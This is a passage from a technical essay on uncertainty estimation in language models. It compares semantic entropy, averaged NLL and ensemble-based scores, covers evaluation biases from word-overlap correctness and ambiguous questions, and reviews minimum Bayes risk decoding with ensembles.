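Grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tests 16 methods on five language models. Its scale again runs from 0% for a random ranking to 100% for a perfect one. On 539 questions with a single correct answer, the averaged NLL scored 58.7%, semantic entropy 58.9% and the probability of a single answer 58.0%, possibly because short factual answers leave little room for paraphrase.

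Length normalisation lowered the averaged NLL's result there from 58.7% to 56.1%, but it helped in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found it harmful in nearly every setting. I don't expect a general rule, because the effect depends on whether longer answers are wrong more often.

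### How evaluations can reward length

Some of these comparisons depend on the rule a program uses to mark answers wrong. A common method measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the overlap covers the whole reference but only one of the answer's six words, so the F1 score is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, which Aichberger and colleagues used for short answers, the program marks this correct answer as wrong.

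The summed NLL of the long answer also tends to be high, so the evaluation credits the uncertainty score with detecting an error that doesn't exist. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a shared bias systematically distorts ROC-AUC. Random labelling mistakes do less harm, because they pull every method's ROC-AUC toward 50%. According to a formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers a ROC-AUC of 80% to 74%, and the ranking of methods stays the same on average.

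Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of judging correctness across four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive under word overlap and similar measures of correctness, but came last when a language model judged correctness. Language-model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much choosing a favourable measure of correctness can improve a method's ranking. When they averaged results over several language-model judges, the averaged NLL was never among the three best methods on a dataset. With the most favourable measure, it ranked in the top three 19% of the time. The share rose from 31% to 56% for answer length and from 38% to 69% for G-NLL.

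G-NLL's lead over the averaged NLL also shrinks when a language model, rather than word overlap, decides whether an answer is correct. On short answers, the lead fell from 4.7 points to 2.9, so scoring by word overlap can't explain all of it.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between Yorkshire and Lancashire when asked where Judi Dench was born. Its averaged NLL is 0.693. The question has one correct answer, Yorkshire, so the data uncertainty is zero and the score comes entirely from model uncertainty.

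*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) explains why entropy is nevertheless useful for such questions. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's distribution. When there is one correct answer, this divergence is the NLL of that answer, and high entropy guarantees that the NLL is substantial. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.611, neither can have a probability above 0.7, so the correct one has an NLL of at least 0.357.

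Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose the average NLL of the correct answers is 0.1 and the entropy is at most 0.325 on 80% of questions. On at least 94% of those low-entropy questions, the model must give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 or more, since a larger number of confident mistakes would push the average NLL above 0.1. If the average NLL is 1, the guaranteed share falls to 45%, so the score is least reliable on subjects where the model's average NLL is high.

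Tomov and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They measured the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger true error. For semantic entropy, this probability ranged from 73% to 91%. Instruction tuning had a larger effect here than in the earlier comparison. It lowered the probability from 91% to 76% for one model and from 87% to 73% for another, but raised it from 80% to 84% for a third.

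The score works because data uncertainty is absent, so "data uncertainty" is a poor name for it. The name fits only if it refers to the unpredictability of the model's own output, which is what Aichberger and colleagues mean by "aleatoric".

### Questions with several answers

Entropy no longer predicts error reliably when a question has several correct answers. To measure this, Tomov and colleagues took questions from *MAQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions with several answers, and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting statements of each answer in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an entropy of 1.1. They did this for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions.

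| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 69–79% | 49–56% | 56–64% |
| Mutual information across three models | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |

All three scores fell close to the chance level of 50%. At the highest levels of ambiguity, many scores were wrongly higher on questions where the model's distribution was more accurate. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a single model's distribution can fix this in general, because the same distribution may be exactly right for one question and badly wrong for another.

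Their definition of error is strict, though. A model that always answers "fuel" has an infinite divergence from the true distribution, yet a user who asked for one component gets a correct answer every time. It is also unclear whether a good model should name each component as often as Wikipedia does. The comparison with TriviaQA is imperfect too, because about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, according to language-model labels in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

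*Why Don't You Know?* avoids the first problem by accepting any valid answer. It uses 539 sets of three related questions. One version has a single answer, one asks for any of several valid answers, and one leaves out so much context that the right response is to ask for clarification. People checked and, where necessary, edited every question. The third column of results mixes the single-answer and unclear questions:

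| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Unclear questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged NLL | 58.7% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 58.9% | 42.9% | 44.4% |

The two kinds of question cause opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, the model spreads its probability across them, which raises the score even if every answer it might give is correct. On unclear questions, models tend to settle on one reading and answer it confidently, so the score is too low. Grouping answers by meaning solves neither problem, because "heat" and "fuel" mean different things and stay in separate groups, and a confident answer to the wrong reading has low entropy however the answers are grouped.

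*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the second error. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film has one answer to give, even though the question is ambiguous. The paper found that larger models had learned more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model tested had learned far fewer than exist. A low score can therefore mean that the question is clear or that the model hasn't learned the other answers.

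To find the alternatives a model can reliably produce, they prompt it to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer those questions. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The number of answers kept helps determine whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or decline.

### Substitutes for a trained ensemble

An ensemble's score is computed from the average of several distributions. For large language models, these can come from separately fine-tuned adapters, varied prompts, clarified questions or different models. In each case, the entropy of the average splits into an average entropy and a mutual information, but the meaning of these two parts depends on what was varied.

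Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the large model unchanged. If the developer trains several adapters on the same data with different random seeds, their disagreement reflects what the fine-tuning leaves undetermined. A set of such adapters is the closest substitute for a trained ensemble, and "total uncertainty" is a reasonable name for its score as long as the name refers to the fine-tuning. All the adapters share the original model's gaps, so they can agree on an error acquired before fine-tuning.

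Varying the prompt keeps the parameters fixed, so disagreement between the answers shows how sensitive the model is to phrasing. This may be a useful warning, but a model can repeat the same mistake for every phrasing. The entropy of the averaged answers is total uncertainty only in the sense that it includes uncertainty about which prompt the user might have written.

When the answers to clarified questions are combined, the aleatoric and epistemic labels are swapped. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of a question and combines the model's answers to them. Suppose a model gives the right actor a probability of 0.9 and the other actor 0.1 for each version of the *Jungle Book* question. The average is an even split, and its entropy of 0.693 divides into an average entropy of 0.325 and a mutual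 information of 0.368, as it did for "no cap". Here the mutual information measures the ambiguity of the question, so it is the aleatoric part. The average entropy remains after clarification and counts as epistemic.

The total also no longer measures the uncertainty of the model's answer to the original question. If the model answers that question with "Scarlett Johansson" 95% of the time, the entropy of its answers is 0.199, well below the total of 0.693.

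Different language models vary in their training data, design and tuning, so their disagreement can expose gaps that changing the random seed would not. It can also reflect differences in style or in interpretation of the question. We can't directly average the next-token probabilities of models with different vocabularies, but we can average their probabilities over meanings. Tomov and colleagues did this with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The mutual information worked well on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA. This can happen, in the extreme example they give, when each model assigns all its probability to a different answer and all those answers are equally correct. Disagreement is then at its maximum, even though the averaged distribution is exactly right.

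### Using an ensemble to choose and withhold outputs

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses several models without computing an averaged NLL. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a set of candidate outputs and picks the one most similar to the others on average. If only identical outputs count as similar, an output's expected similarity is its probability, so the method picks the most likely output. With a softer measure, such as word overlap, paraphrases raise one another's expected similarity.

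Their version draws the candidates from several models. They compared one model with four models sampled around the result of a single training run, and with four models from separate runs. The table gives BLEU when they pooled all the candidates, using beam search for the models trained from scratch:

| Translation task | One model | Four from one run | Four separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, fine-tuned adapters | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
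| English-German, trained from scratch | 27.53 | 27.52 | 28.99 |
| German-English, trained from scratch | 36.07 | 35.78 | 38.30 |

Using models from separate runs helped in all three cases. Using models from a single run helped only with adapters, where the models' outputs also differed more from one another. Across the experiments, more varied outputs generally went with better results. Combining three different prompted language models raised BLEU from 24.59 to 29.12 on another German-English test, but the combination also had more candidates.

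Daheim and colleagues then used expected similarity to decide which translations to withhold. When they sampled candidates at random, even a single model gave a useful ranking, and ensembles improved on it. With beam search, the single-model ranking failed completely, and averaging the ensemble members' probabilities for each token was sometimes unreliable. Combining separate candidate sets from each model worked much better. A likely explanation is that the outputs in one beam resemble each other regardless of the model's uncertainty.

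This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from how similar a beam's outputs are, but it doesn't directly test the averaged NLL in Shifts, which uses the outputs' probabilities. Some of the ensembles' advantage may also come from better translations, as with the Shifts retention curves.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all of these language-model results concern wrong or low-quality outputs. Ielanskyi and colleagues separately test two other uses, detecting inputs from outside the usual data and detecting corrupted inputs. For the second, they shuffle a growing share of the words in a passage and check whether uncertainty in answering a question about the passage rises.

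The best method depended on the purpose. Length normalisation helped perplexity and semantic entropy detect shuffled passages, although it was harmful almost everywhere else. The length of the beam search answer was also a very strong signal of shuffling, even without the model's probabilities.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to define for a model trained on much of the public internet. Ielanskyi and colleagues use questions without a settled answer and questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Neither is much like the move from news to Reddit in Shifts, because the questions can be in ordinary language and lack only an answer. A score that detects such questions might therefore miss slang, and vice versa.
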